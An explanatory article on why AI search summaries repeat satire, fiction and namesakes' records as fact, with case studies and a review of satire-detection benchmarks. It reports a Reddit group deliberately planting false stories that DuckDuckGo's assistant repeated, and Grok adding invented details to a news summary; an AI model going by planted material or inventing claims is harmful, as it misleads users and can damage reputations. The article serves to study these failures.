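# Why search-based AI summaries mistake satire for fact and mix up people who share a name

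## How a search-based summary is made and what it takes for granted

A search-based summary is an answer that a language model writes from web pages retrieved for the user's query. Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation. A language model is a program that produces text after training on very large amounts of it. The best-known examples of search-based summaries are AI Overviews, the short answers on Google's ordinary results page; AI Mode, a separate part of Google Search where people can ask follow-up questions; and the search function of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Google reported more than 1.5 billion users of AI Overviews in *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025). The answers usually link to their source pages so that readers can check them.

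A summary may repeat a joke as fact or attach one person's record to someone else with the same name. Checking the links may not catch either error, because the linked page exists and contains the words. The error arises when the system uses the page to produce an answer.

### From query to cited answer

The software usually begins by rewriting the question as one or more searches. Search Engine Journal reports that, according to Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, the system splits a complex query into several smaller ones, retrieves results for each, and combines them into one answer. Google calls this query fan-out. In its example, a question about a lawn full of weeds leads to separate searches on herbicides, weeding without chemicals, and prevention. ChatGPT does something similar. In an example from OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a researcher asks for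 the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after reading the results, for "CHS-114 conference 2025".

This causes no problems for a question about a lawn, but questions about people are harder. They often depend on something the user knows but hasn't typed, such as the town where the person lives, and a short keyword query can drop even details the user did type. Separate searches for someone's education, career and court cases may each return the person with that name who is most prominent in that area, so the results may be about different people.

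Next comes retrieval, the search for text relevant to each query. Google and OpenAI do not publish their formulas, but a common research method fits on one line. Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional RAG LLMs*, used one encoder to turn each query *q* into a list of numbers E(*q*), and another to turn each passage *p* into a list F(*p*). For every query they kept the 200 passages with the highest inner product:

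score(*q*, *p*) = E(*q*) · F(*p*) = E₁(*q*)F₁(*p*) + E₂(*q*)F₂(*p*) + …

Training shapes the two encoders so that this sum is high when the passage is about the subject of the query. It doesn't reward them for favoring sincere passages, so a parody of a council notice about parking can score as well as the notice itself. A passage about the wrong John Smith also matches "John Smith" perfectly. When the web has little or no serious material on a query, which search engineers call a data void, a parody may be the best match available.

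Because most of a web page is irrelevant to any one query, the model often receives only a passage from it. In a guide for website owners, Google says they need not split up their pages because its systems can find and show "the relevant piece", but it does not specify there how much of the surrounding page the model also receives. For a satirical article, the missing text may include the site's name, a "Humour" label above the column, a disclaimer in the footer and the absurd headlines alongside. For a news report about a person, it may include the opening paragraph, where reporters tend to put the person's age, home town and employer. Later paragraphs often identify the person only by surname.

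The system then ranks the candidate pages to choose which ones to use. Google applies its long-standing quality and ranking systems here, and they do favour reliable sites. But reliability is mostly a property of a site or page, and a respectable newspaper also prints humour columns and April Fools' stories. A reliable source also does nothing to prevent mix-ups between people who share a name, because an accurate court report in an excellent newspaper may be about a different person from the one the user searched for.

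The model then condenses passages by different authors, in different tones, into a few sentences of neutral prose, and any hint of mockery in the original wording can disappear. Reichman and colleagues point out that most benchmarks for this kind of system supply Wikipedia-like passages in a factual tone. A system can therefore do well on these tests without having to handle sources that aren't serious.

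A system may add citations before, during or after writing the summary. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, the company's models identify further supporting pages while they generate the response. These links are included because they fit the answer, so they help readers see where a statement comes from but are much less useful for judging whether it is a joke.

### What Google and OpenAI disclose

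AI Overviews and AI Mode draw their web sources from the same index as Google's ordinary search results. A page qualifies if Google has indexed it and is allowed to show a snippet of it, and if the site takes part in the generative features through Search Console, Google's tool for website owners. A page's genre doesn't affect whether it qualifies, although Google describes later filters meant to keep satirical content out of AI Overviews. Both products also use the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things.

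The models behind Google's search summaries changed several times in 2026. In January, Google announced in *Just ask anything* that Gemini 3 was the new default for AI Overviews worldwide. Until then, a router had sent it only the most difficult questions, according to Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews*. On 12 November, Google made a newer model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the default in AI Mode for all users and also used it for the hardest AI Overviews questions, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*. This leaves open whether Gemini 3 still writes the easier overviews. Subscribers to Google's paid AI plans have also been able to choose Gemini 4 Neon since 3 December, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers*.

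A user cannot easily tell which of these produced a given answer. In *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header*, Schwartz (2026) noted in mid-November that the AI Mode header no longer shows the model's name. Google warns that AI Overviews and AI Mode may use different models and techniques, so their answers and links may differ. A screenshot of a bad answer is therefore evidence about only one product on one day, and the same query a month later may go to a different model.

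OpenAI discloses less. When it launched ChatGPT search in 2024, it described the model as a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, and an OpenAI vice president confirmed that Microsoft's Bing was one of several search engines that the product used (Fortune, 2024). Both statements may be out of date by late 2026. On its current help page, OpenAI names no model for search answers in general (it mentions GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, but only for restaurant reservations). It tells website owners to allow its crawler, OAI-SearchBot, and adds that ChatGPT "sometimes partners with other search providers".

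Peec, a firm that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, tried to identify the rest of ChatGPT's sources from outside OpenAI. In September 2026 it published a list of OpenAI's own index and at least eight external channels, based on events visible in ChatGPT's server traffic and on public confirmations. Some of the channels scrape Google's results; others are Yelp, TripAdvisor and a Microsoft service called Web IQ. Peec's product chief also picked a website that had no search traffic and asked only ChatGPT about it on certain days. Google's statistics for the site jumped on those days. This is decent evidence that Google results still reach ChatGPT, though the full list remains Peec's inference.

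OpenAI's index is also growing. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, says its signals helped OpenAI add hundreds of millions of pages, according to *ChatGPT Search Can Draw On More Pages After A Cloudflare Pilot* (Southern, 2026). Sites do not seem to need a licensing deal with OpenAI to be included. *ChatGPT's Search Index Serves Small Sites Too, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reported no difference in how the index served licensed and unlicensed sites. More pages should mean fewer data voids, but presumably also more parodies and more people who share a name.

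### Support, truth and invention

Irony is saying something other than what one means. Sarcasm is irony aimed at a target, as when someone says "lovely parking" to a driver who has taken up two bays. Satire is a work that uses irony or exaggeration to criticise or amuse, and it can be a whole article or website. Deadpan humour is the difficult case for software because nothing in the wording signals a joke, so a deadpan sentence can be identical to a sincere one. Namesakes are different people who share a name.

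A sentence in a summary has source support when the cited passage contains the same statement. A summary is faithful when the passages the model received support every sentence in it. Invention, usually called hallucination, happens when the model adds a statement that no passage contains, though that statement can be true if the model learned the fact in training. Truth depends on the world, so a faithful summary can still be false if a passage is wrong, meant as a joke, or about someone else.

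Google made much the same distinction in 2024, when it defended AI Overviews after the feature had produced some widely mocked answers. It wrote that AI Overviews generally does not "hallucinate", and that its mistakes usually have other causes: a misread query, a missed nuance of language on a web page, or a shortage of good information. Google even said that an overview about eating rocks had "faithfully" linked to its source, which was satire. This explanation is fair but less reassuring than it sounds, because a reader who follows bad advice is no better off if the advice had a source.

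Google's 2025 document uses "hallucination" more broadly, for any inaccurate information that the model presents with confidence, which would include repeated satire. The narrow sense, in which the model invents something its passages don't support, is more useful here because invention and repeated satire need different remedies. Tying a model more closely to its passages reduces invention, but it doesn't help when a passage is itself a joke. It could even make that error more likely if it stops the model from using information from its training.

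### Two premises that nobody writes down

Suppose a user asks about a person called N, and a retrieved passage contains the sentence "N did X". To get from there to an answer about the person the user has in mind, the following all have to hold:

1. The passage contains the sentence "N did X".
2. The author means the sentence literally.
3. The author's N is the user's N.
4. The author is right.

Source support means only that the passage contains the statement. Whether the author is right is a question of reliability, which search engines have worked on for decades. A summary also relies on the sincerity assumption, that the author of a source means its words literally, and the identity assumption, that the source is about the person named in the query. If either assumption is false, the statement doesn't belong in the answer, however reliable the source is.

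A passage usually doesn't state whether its writer is serious or which person of a given name it is about. Serious reporters don't say that they are serious, and deadpan satirists deliberately leave out any sign that they are joking. Court reporters don't list the other people who share a defendant's name. Human readers fill these gaps with other knowledge, such as what sort of website they are on or that their neighbour was never in Exeter. Much of that knowledge comes from parts of the page, and of the user's situation, that retrieval tends to strip away.

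Better sources are not enough, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 1% of a newspaper's articles are jokes, 97% of its serious claims are correct, and there is a 30% chance that the N in its court report is a different person with the same name. The inference then holds with a probability of 0.99 × 0.70 × 0.97, or about 0.67. If the newspaper published no jokes and made no errors, the probability would rise only to 0.70. A second newspaper that covered the same trial would hardly help, because if the first report is about the wrong man, the second is too.

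A summary can also go wrong when its source isn't sincere. Suppose a humour site in a seaside town called Port Ellery publishes this: "From 1 March, Port Ellery council will charge residents £12 a year to use benches that face the sea. Benches that face the car park will remain free." The site's motto, at the top of every page, is "All the news we could be bothered to make up". Somebody hears about the charge in a pub and searches for "Port Ellery bench charge". The council has never considered such a charge and has published nothing about it, so the humour site is the only match. The summary reads: "Port Ellery council charges residents £12 a year to use sea-facing benches, starting on 1 March. Benches facing the car park are free." Both sentences link to the article, and the article contains both statements. But the passage the model used did not include the motto, which would have shown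 that the article was a joke.

Failures of the identity assumption are harder to notice. Suppose a homeowner looks up Tobias Fennimore, a surveyor, before hiring him. One retrieved page, from his firm, states that Tobias Fennimore has worked as a surveyor in Carlisle since 2009. Another is a newspaper report that Tobias Fennimore, 44, pleaded guilty to fraud in 2017. The report is about a car dealer in Exeter, but the system did not pass on the paragraph that gives his trade and city. The summary reads: "Tobias Fennimore has worked as a surveyor in Carlisle since 2009. He pleaded guilty to fraud in 2017." Each sentence links to an accurate page, but the answer as a whole is false and could ruin the surveyor's reputation. Treating two people's records as one person's in this way is called a false merge.

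The Fennimore answer goes wrong at the word "he", which neither page supplied. Strictly read, the second sentence lacks source support, since the newspaper never reported that a Carlisle surveyor had pleaded guilty to anything. But a check that compares names one sentence at a time will miss this. Replacing "he" with "Tobias Fennimore" would make the sentence match the newspaper almost word for word, and the homeowner would still read it as being about the surveyor.

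## How satire and jokes reach a summary as facts

The Port Ellery bench charge is invented, but a similar real case occurred in May 2024, just after Google launched AI Overviews across the United States. The Journal (2024) reported that AI Overviews told users who asked how many rocks to eat that "you should eat at least one small rock per day", and attributed the advice to geologists at the University of California, Berkeley. It also recommended gravel, geodes or pebbles with each meal, and suggested hiding rocks in ice cream or peanut butter.

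The advice came from The Onion, an American satirical newspaper, but the overview linked to the website of ResFrac, a geological software company, where few people would expect to find a joke.

### Rocks, glue and the data void

ResFrac posted the text of The Onion's piece on its site in 2021, with a link to the full article, because the man in the photograph is a geophysicist who advises the company. The text of ResFrac's *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021) never mentions The Onion, apart from a note the company added in May 2024 to welcome "our AI visitors".

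Google blamed a data void. It said that practically nobody had asked the question before screenshots of the answer spread, and that few serious pages discussed it, so ResFrac's copy was one of the only pages available. Google confirmed that this answer was real, though it complained that many faked screenshots were also being shared at the time.

The lack of serious pages on the question explains quite well why the system retrieved The Onion's page. Anyone who asks how many rocks to eat assumes that there is a right number, and humorists, unlike serious writers, have a reason to publish a page that shares this assumption. The Onion's text gives an amount and a frequency and cites a group of experts, so it probably matches the query better than a doctor's page on swallowed stones, which recommends no amount.

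It doesn't explain why the system treated the page as serious. ResFrac's copy lacked The Onion's name but kept the jokes. It describes a five-pound cobblestone as medium-sized and ends with people in hospital after trying to eat boulders. Those details were grounds for doubt, and the language model had presumably also been trained on plenty of text about what people can and cannot eat.

Even with this void, Google could have shown the links without a summary, and it later restricted overviews for nonsensical questions. How empty the void is also depends on how the system interprets the question. Doctors have written a good deal about swallowed objects, and about pica, a disorder in which people eat things that aren't food. If the system had also searched for whether eating rocks is safe, it would have found serious pages.

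Part of the problem predates AI Overviews. The Journal reproduced a post by Tom Warren, a technology journalist, who pointed out that the rocks text had also appeared as a featured snippet, a box above the ordinary results in which Google quotes a passage from one page without a language model rewriting it. So Google's systems could select this joke as an answer even without generating any text. Google said at the time that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, which is less reassuring given that a snippet had shown the same joke.

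Rewriting can still make things worse by removing the source of a claim. The first version of the overview named the geologists, so a sceptical reader could look them up. Fortune (2024) quoted another version that began "Eating the right rocks can be good for you" and gave their mineral content as the reason, presenting the advice as fact without naming the geologists.

The overview linked to ResFrac's page, so the text most likely reached the model through retrieval when somebody typed the question. ResFrac called the episode a case study in the training of large language models, but training was probably not the cause.

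Another famous AI Overview from the same weeks suggested that cooks "mix about 1/8 cup of Elmer's glue in with the sauce" to stop cheese sliding off a pizza, and added that non-toxic glue would work. The Journal traced this to a ten-year-old thread on Reddit, a discussion site, and to a user with an obscene screen name. A data void can't explain why the joke was used, because cookery sites have plenty of serious advice about the problem.

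The glue comment also shows why forums are difficult sources. It reads like a recipe, with a measured quantity, a brand and a safety note. Forum comments normally have no label to mark them as jokes, but people who read the thread could see the user's name and the other replies, and they knew what forums are like. Google conceded that some overviews had used "sarcastic or troll-y content" from forums, but it also called forums a great source of first-hand information. That is fair, since a sincere cook may well have answered in the same thread.

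### Copies that lose the label

ResFrac at least linked to the original. In other cases, sites repeat the claim without saying it's a joke and don't include the author's correction.

Ben Black runs Cwmbran Life, a community news site in south Wales, and for several years he published a fake story every April Fools' Day. In 2020 he wrote that Guinness World Records had recognised Cwmbran as the town with the most roundabouts per square kilometre. He made up the roundabout figure and a quotation from a resident. According to the BBC's *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news*, he marked the story as a prank the same afternoon. The next day he found that a larger national news site had published it without his permission. He tried and failed to get that version removed.

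Five years later, on 1 April 2025, Black searched for his old stories and found an AI Overview stating that Cwmbran reportedly had the world's highest concentration of roundabouts. An article from a driving-lessons site, directly below it, made the same claim. Silicon UK's *Google AI Presents April Fool's Joke As True* found that Yahoo News UK was still carrying a 2020 article that treated the record as real, and that the news agency UPI seemed to have published one and since deleted it. Silicon UK also wrote that Black added the label only after he found the overview, though the BBC, which spoke to him, is the better source on that point.

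It isn't clear which of these pages the overview used. If it used Black's own, the system missed or ignored the marking that identified the story as a prank. The copies had no such marking, and one published a day late would also have lost the April 1 date, which is readers' best clue that a story is an April Fools' joke.

Little in the wording of Black's story shows that it is a joke. Unlike the rocks article, it is deadpan, and its claim is only slightly odd. Guinness World Records does have an entry for the most roundabouts within a single roundabout, according to Silicon UK. The Plough Roundabout in Hemel Hempstead holds that record, with six. Editors at several outlets seem to have believed Black's story long before any AI system repeated it.

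Readers can tell from the word "reportedly" in the overview that Google hasn't confirmed the claim, so they may wonder whether the report is accurate. But the word gives them no reason to suspect that the author was joking.

Copies do further damage because they look like confirmation. Someone who finds the same record on Yahoo, on UPI and on a site for learner drivers will naturally think that three publishers vouch for it. A little probability shows how misleading this is. Take the odds that the record is real, and multiply them by one factor for each report. The factor is how much more likely that report is to exist if the record is real than if it isn't, given the reports already published:

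odds after reading = odds before reading × r₁ × r₂ × r₃

Suppose, with invented figures, that the record has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real before anyone writes about it, and that a local news story is 20 times as likely to appear if it is real. One story raises the chance to about 2%. Three independently reported stories would multiply the odds by 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000, raising the chance to about 89%. But if the second and third sites copy the first story without checking, they will run it whether or not the record is real, so r₂ and r₃ are both 1 and the chance stays at about 2%.

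Google wrote in 2024 that it built AI Overviews to show only information that top web results back up. An uncorrected joke can easily meet that standard once a few sites have copied it. Readers who check the results themselves can be misled in the same way. Anyone who scrolled down from the Cwmbran overview would have found the same claim on the driving site.

An author can also admit to a joke on a different page. A critic who posts as Neuroskeptic invented "Kyloren syndrome", named after a Star Wars villain, to expose flaws in scientific publishing. Seven years later, The Decoder reported, an AI Overview described it as a real disease that mothers pass to their children through mutations in mitochondrial DNA. A made-up disease starts with a data void because no doctor has ever treated a patient for it. Neuroskeptic said they would have thought twice about the hoax had they known this would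 happen. Black told the BBC he would not publish another fake story.

Even when people write posts independently, their agreement is no evidence of a fact if they are all making the same joke. In April 2024 the basketball player Klay Thompson missed all ten of his shots in a game, and users of the social network X joked that he was "throwing bricks", basketball slang for missing badly. Grok, the chatbot X used to summarize popular posts, then reported as news that Thompson had damaged homes in Sacramento with bricks. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot turns viral X jokes into fake news* (2024) reports that the story reached number five on X's list of trending stories. Columbia Journalism Review also concluded that the story appeared to come from a joke.

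The many posts about bricks showed that Thompson had played badly and that fans found it funny. Taken literally, they looked like accounts from many witnesses to a crime. Grok then added details that no fan had supplied, including broken windows and an investigation by the authorities. Comparing the summary with the posts could have reliably caught these inventions, but might have missed the misread slang.

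A summary can present a joke as news even when people are clearly laughing at it. In June 2024, GeekWire reported on automatic summaries of the comments under posts by The Needling, a satirical site in Seattle. One summary called the satirical story a report, even though it described some of the comments as humorous and others as sceptical about the story's claims.

### Comedy from a serious broadcaster

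A joke can look respectable without being copied if a respected outlet publishes it. A clear example is in the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study in which journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded AI answers about the news. On 4 June 2025, Radio France asked Google's chatbot Gemini, in French, whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. The question was about a gesture Musk made at a rally for Donald Trump's inauguration that January.

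Gemini answered that, according to Radio France, Musk had allegedly given one. Its evidence was a comedy segment called "Charline Explodes the Facts". The answer repeated a lewd pun about Musk's right arm in the same neutral tone as the rest. Radio France's evaluator called the use of the segment a "big problem" and objected that the chatbot had used the broadcaster's name without saying that the source was humorous.

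The answer's link for the segment led to a video from The Telegraph, a British newspaper, which contained none of the information. Gemini also misquoted the comedian, whose line was "Très explicite, c'était pas un « coucou nazi »". It changed the tense and added "non, non" at the end.

In that line, *coucou* is a cheery French "hi there", and the joke is presumably that the gesture was far too explicit to pass for a little Nazi wave. Read literally, though, the words could mean that the gesture wasn't a Nazi greeting at all, and the added "non, non" strengthens that reading. A system that misses the joke could report the opposite of what the comedian meant.

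Checking the link and the quotation would have exposed two of these faults, but not the use of a comedian's routine as evidence on a serious question.

Unlike the rocks and roundabouts examples, this satire was about a real event. People disagree about what Musk's gesture meant, and a comedian is entitled to a view. Gemini's mistake was to present that view as part of Radio France's reporting. A data void is unlikely to explain the mistake, because news organisations had covered the gesture heavily.

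The test may have encouraged the error. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own material where possible, which could have led Gemini to choose Radio France comedy over a news report from elsewhere. Most people don't phrase their questions that way, but asking for a trusted source is sensible, and here it seems to have made the answer worse.

In another answer from the study, the satire was harder to notice. Radio France asked Perplexity, an AI search service, why people hate Tesla, Musk's car company. Part of the reply, taken from a satirical column, said that arriving in a Tesla at a "left-wing" family dinner could now provoke hostility, and even shame in the owner. The answer didn't identify this as satire, and the rest of it was factual. The Dutch broadcaster NOS/NPO also found Perplexity using satirical material without making that clear.

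Few readers would question the Tesla sentence, which might even be true of some families. A columnist exaggerated a real attitude for comic effect, and the summary presented the exaggeration as an observation about society. Errors like this are probably much harder to notice than advice to eat rocks, so lists of famous AI mistakes likely underrepresent them.

Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, complained in the study that the assistants treat all sources as equally reliable. Judging outlets better would help them handle anonymous blogs and forums, but not comedy from Radio France.

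### Fiction and fakes in 2026

There are few well-documented cases from 2026 of search summaries presenting ordinary satire as fact. The systems may have improved, since Google has limited satire in AI Overviews and changed the models behind them. Journalists may also have lost interest because the story is no longer new. The reason can't be determined from case reports, because people report only the errors they notice. The best-documented cases from 2026 involve related kinds of material.

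The SCP Foundation is a shared fictional horror world whose writers describe monsters and cursed objects in the style of official files. In June 2026, Harrison Dupré reported in *Google's AI Overviews Feature Is Telling Users That SCP Horror Fiction Entities Are Real* that at least 20 AI Overviews had presented such entries as fact. One described a dead man, identified by DNA and dental records, whose head walks along the seabed like a crab. Another, about a toaster that makes people speak of it in the first person, began, "Hello, I am SCP-426, an ordinary four-slice retro toaster".

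These stories aren't satire, but they end up as facts in a summary for the same reason as deadpan humour. The writers imitate the form of a factual record, and the notice that the stories are fiction is elsewhere on the site. Harrison Dupré describes that notice as prominent. The overviews mostly left it out, although some referred to the "lore" or "universe" of the stories. Most people who search for these code numbers are probably fans who know the stories are fiction, but a child who has seen a frightening clip may not.

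The SCP case also tests whether a data void excuses the error. No serious source on SCP-565, the walking head, can exist, yet WinBuzzer's *Google AI Overviews State Some Fiction-Content as Facts* (2026) noted that Google's AI Mode labelled it as fictional. Google could therefore handle the same void correctly in another product. Later checks could not reproduce the SCP-565 overview, so Google may have changed something, or the answer may vary from one search to the next.

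In a second case from June 2026, members of a Reddit group called r/poisonai posted false stories for AI systems to pick up, as a joke at AI's expense. DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers above its search results, then reported that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* records that the answer cited a false article and an unrelated ABC News report. The ABC link made the answer look better supported than it was.

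It is debatable whether this counts as satire. The group's members knew that the stories were absurd, and part of the fun was seeing a machine repeat them. Unlike ordinary satirists, who hope that readers will get the joke, they wanted the software to treat the stories as fact. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) treats the episode as a coordinated campaign. The entry, which is itself AI-generated, attributes the answer partly to hallucination, but an answer that cites the false article looks much more like repetition.

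In July 2026, ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, described a case that involved no joke. Its reporters were looking into a Texas businessman when they found a website for Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, a company he had registered. According to the site, the company had more than 850 employees and room for 28 million barrels of oil at six locations. An AI Overview described the business as genuine. When a reporter searched for an award the company claimed on its site, another overview listed the company among the award's notable recent recipients.

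The company is legally real, but everything on its website appears to be fictional. The phone numbers were dead, and other websites listed some of them for a baklava caterer and a taxi service. ProPublica's reporters found no trace of the company's executives. In the site's code, they found a leftover message inviting the user to request a missing feature in the "next prompt". They traced the site to Hostinger, which sells an AI website builder for $2.99 a month. Hostinger took the site down after ProPublica asked about it.

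Google replied, much as it had about the rocks answer two years earlier, that good information may not exist for uncommon search terms. Again, this explains what the system retrieved but not why the overview presented it as fact. A system that recognised satire could have avoided the rocks mistake, since The Onion's author never meant people to eat rocks, but the Brownsville pages contained no joke to recognise. ProPublica never learned who made them or why, and its reporters uncovered the fiction by checking the site's claims against outside sources, partly by calling the phone numbers.

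## What tests of irony and satire detection show

Reported cases can't show how often search-based summaries take jokes literally. Researchers come closer to measuring this with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of texts with an answer key. They ask a program which texts are sarcastic or satirical and count how often its answers match the key. The score therefore depends heavily on how researchers built the key, and their methods vary widely.

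### How people recognise satire

Readers can often recognize satire because a claim clashes with what they know about the world. Most people need no disclaimer to see that advice to eat a rock every day is a joke. But the knowledge required can be local. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2020), which proposed using the knowledge stored in language models to detect satirical news, noted that people without the right cultural background may have trouble telling satire from real news. A plausible false claim, such as the one about Cwmbran's roundabouts, also doesn't clash with what readers know.

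A clash shows only that something is wrong with a claim. The writer could be mistaken, lying, writing fiction or joking, so the reader also has to work out what the writer intended. Basketball fans who posted about Klay Thompson and bricks wanted to tease him, and anyone who understood that knew no houses had been damaged.

The outlet is the quickest cue that an article is satire. Someone who knows The Onion expects a joke before reading the article. Stöckl (2018), in *Detecting Satire in the News with Machine Learning*, pointed out that people rely heavily on knowing who published something when they decide whether to trust it. This cue requires no understanding of the text, which makes it fast for readers but complicates test design. It also stops working when a passage appears without its outlet's name, as in ResFrac's copy of the rocks article.

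### Who decides what counts as sarcasm

The easiest way to label posts as sarcastic or sincere is to use the tags that writers add themselves. Researchers collect posts tagged #sarcasm on Twitter, or ending in "/s" on Reddit, and treat other posts as sincere. This gives them thousands of labeled examples without anyone reading them, but it mislabels posts in both directions. Someone who writes that #sarcasm annoys them is probably serious, and most sarcastic people don't tag their jokes. Those who do may be tagging jokes that readers would otherwise miss.

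Other researchers ask readers to label the posts, but readers can't know what the author intended and often disagree with the tags. In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) checked an older collection in which annotators had read tweets with the tags removed. Of the 831 surviving tweets that originally had a sarcasm tag, the annotators had labeled 486 (58%) as not sarcastic.

Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users for one sarcastic tweet and three sincere ones from their own accounts, so the labels came from the people who wrote the tweets. Each user also explained the joke in the sarcastic tweet and rephrased it as a sincere statement. A linguist then removed tweets with unclear explanations. The final collection held 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 sincere ones.

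One of the tweets thanked a writer for being so entertaining at a book signing in Edinburgh. The person who posted it explained that the writer had in fact berated them there and accused them of lying about having a flight to catch. Even a skilled reader couldn't detect the sarcasm from the tweet alone, because a happy fan would write the same words.

To compare people with programs, Oprea and Magdy used the F-score, which most of the studies below also use:

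F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F-score combines precision, the share of texts labelled sarcastic that really are, and recall, the share of sarcastic texts that the program finds. When other readers labelled the tweets, their F-score against the writers' own labels was 61.6%. The best detection program reached 36.4%, although similar programs had scored up to 87.4% on older collections.

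Part of that fall comes from the smaller share of sarcastic texts in iSarcasm. A program that labels every text sarcastic gets an F-score of 67% on a collection that is half sarcastic, but only 30% on one with iSarcasm's proportions. The human readers faced those proportions too, so it is fair to compare 61.6% with 36.4%.

The tweet authors' own labels are the right ones for testing the assumption that a text is sincere. Readers' fairly low score also suggests a limit on how well any system could do from the words alone. The collection is a better guide to forum comments, such as the one about pizza glue, than to spoof news articles, since the linguist classed only 82 of the tweets as satire.

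### Learning the outlet instead of the joke

Tests of news satire detection usually label each item by the outlet that published it. *Sarcasm Detection using Hybrid Neural Network* (2019) introduced a collection of 26,709 headlines, labeling all those from The Onion as sarcastic and all those from HuffPost, an American news site, as sincere. It argued that these labels contain much less noise than hashtags, since professionals write the headlines and The Onion exists only to publish sarcastic news. According to *News Headlines Dataset For Sarcasm Detection* (2022), scripts copied the headlines from two sections of The Onion, then from HuffPost's much larger archive, which the compilers cut down to a similar size.

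The labels are probably nearly all correct. But any difference between the two outlets also predicts the label, including their usual topics, headline length and stock phrases such as The Onion's "area man". A program could score very well by learning these differences and still fail on a satirical site with a different style.

Stöckl tested satire detection on about 64,000 German-language articles, using a simple classifier that weighs words and pairs of words. He first removed publishers' marks, authors' names and footers so that the classifier couldn't rely on the outlet's name. On a random sample of articles from outlets in the training data, its F-score was 96.9%. But the same kind of classifier also identified an article's publisher correctly 98.4% of the time, so removing the names did little to hide the outlets.

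Stöckl then left one newspaper and one satirical site out of the training data and tested the classifier on them. The F-score fell to 76.3%, and the classifier missed a quarter of the satire. Its accuracy was 88.2%, but calling every article serious would have been right 75% of the time.

In the best-known study of this problem, *Adversarial Training for Satire Detection*, McHardy, Adel and Klinger (2019) argued that classifiers mostly learn the characteristics of publishers when articles are labelled as satire or regular news by outlet. They tried to train a model that would not rely on those characteristics, using almost 330,000 German articles from four regular news sites and 11 satirical ones. They also found a weakness in an earlier collection, which used different satirical sites for training and testing but did not keep the regular sites separate. A classifier could therefore learn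 to recognise the regular newspapers and call everything else satire.

Their model has three parts. A shared component turns an article into a set of numerical features. From these features, a second component predicts whether the article is satire, and a third predicts who published it. During training, the publisher component learns to do its job as well as it can, while the shared component learns to make that job harder. Each training step changes the shared component's parameters θ as follows:

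θ ← θ − η (∂Jₛ/∂θ − λ ∂Jₚ/∂θ)

Here Jₛ is the error in predicting satire, Jₚ is the error in predicting the publisher, and η is the step size. Subtracting the first derivative reduces the satire error, while the minus sign before λ makes the step increase the publisher error. The features should end up useful for recognising satire but not publishers. A larger λ puts more weight on hiding the publisher.

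With λ at 0.2, the F-score for naming the publisher fell from 49.3% to 39.5%. Always naming the most common newspaper would have scored 37.8%, so the model retained little information about the outlet. The F-score for satire fell only from 66.5% to 66.0%. With λ at 0.7, the model could no longer identify publishers, but its satire score also dropped, to 56.6%. Some of the same clues evidently help identify both the publisher and satire, which makes sense because a satirical site's house style is part of its humor.

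McHardy and colleagues also looked at which words the model weighted most. One article from the satirical site Der Postillon began with "dpo", a parody of the German news agency dpa. The ordinary model focused on those three letters. The retrained model ignored them but gave heavy weight to the words for "series of murders", which are not an obvious sign of humour. More convincingly, in an article about a proposal to let refugees' families join them only if their mothers-in-law came too, the retrained model gave heavy weight to the mention of mothers-in-law.

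The experiment is good evidence that the shortcut exists and that training can weaken it. It is weaker evidence that the retrained model would recognise an unfamiliar satirical site, because McHardy and colleagues divided the articles at random, so any outlet could appear in both training and testing. *FreSaDa* (2021), for French, and *SaRoCo* (2021), for Romanian, address this more directly by using different outlets for training and testing. On *SaRoCo*, the classifiers' accuracy stayed below 73%, while people reached 87%.

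Language models still sometimes confuse satire with fake news. *WISE* (Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury, 2026) tested how well ten fairly small models could tell the two apart, using 20,000 titles of Reddit posts, half of them satire. The best model, MiniLM, was right 87.6% of the time. The labels came from *r/Fakeddit* (Nakamura, Levy and Wang, 2019), which labelled posts by the forum they came from.

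The satire came from four forums, including one for The Onion and one for fake album covers. Half of the "fake news" was comments from a forum where people edit photographs for fun, with captions such as "three corgis larping at the beach". A program can distinguish such a caption from an Onion headline without understanding satire. Nakamura and colleagues had removed some obvious clues from the titles, such as the forum's tag for photo contests. Even so, their best classifier, which also used the pictures, misclassified only 3.3% of the edited photographs, compared with 32.8% of the satire.

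The smallest model in *WISE* also seems to have used a shortcut. With about 4.4 million parameters, it is tiny for a language model and can't know much about the world, yet it was right 82.4% of the time. The test contained no serious news, so it is weak evidence of whether a system can tell a parody of a council notice from a real one.

### Language models and deadpan jokes

Large language models can take these tests without being trained on them, so they have less chance to learn an outlet's habits from the benchmark. Early results were unimpressive. In 2023, students at a summer school asked ChatGPT to classify 100 news headlines. According to De Giorgis, Tietz and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Web and Creative AI*, it recognised 43 of the 50 sincere headlines but only 28 of the 50 sarcastic ones.

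A larger study, *SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), reached a similar conclusion. It compared 11 prompted large language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, with smaller models trained on each of six collections of text. The smaller models did better overall. GPT-4 Turbo beat one of them, RoBERTa, by 78.7% to 69.9% on a collection of online arguments, but it did poorly on a collection labelled by the people who wrote the texts.

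The trained models had an advantage because they had learned from examples labelled in the same way as the test. They could pick up the habits of a particular group of annotators or of people who use hashtags, while the large models had at most a few examples in the prompt. *SarcasmBench* is now mostly of historical interest, since developers have replaced all the models it tested.

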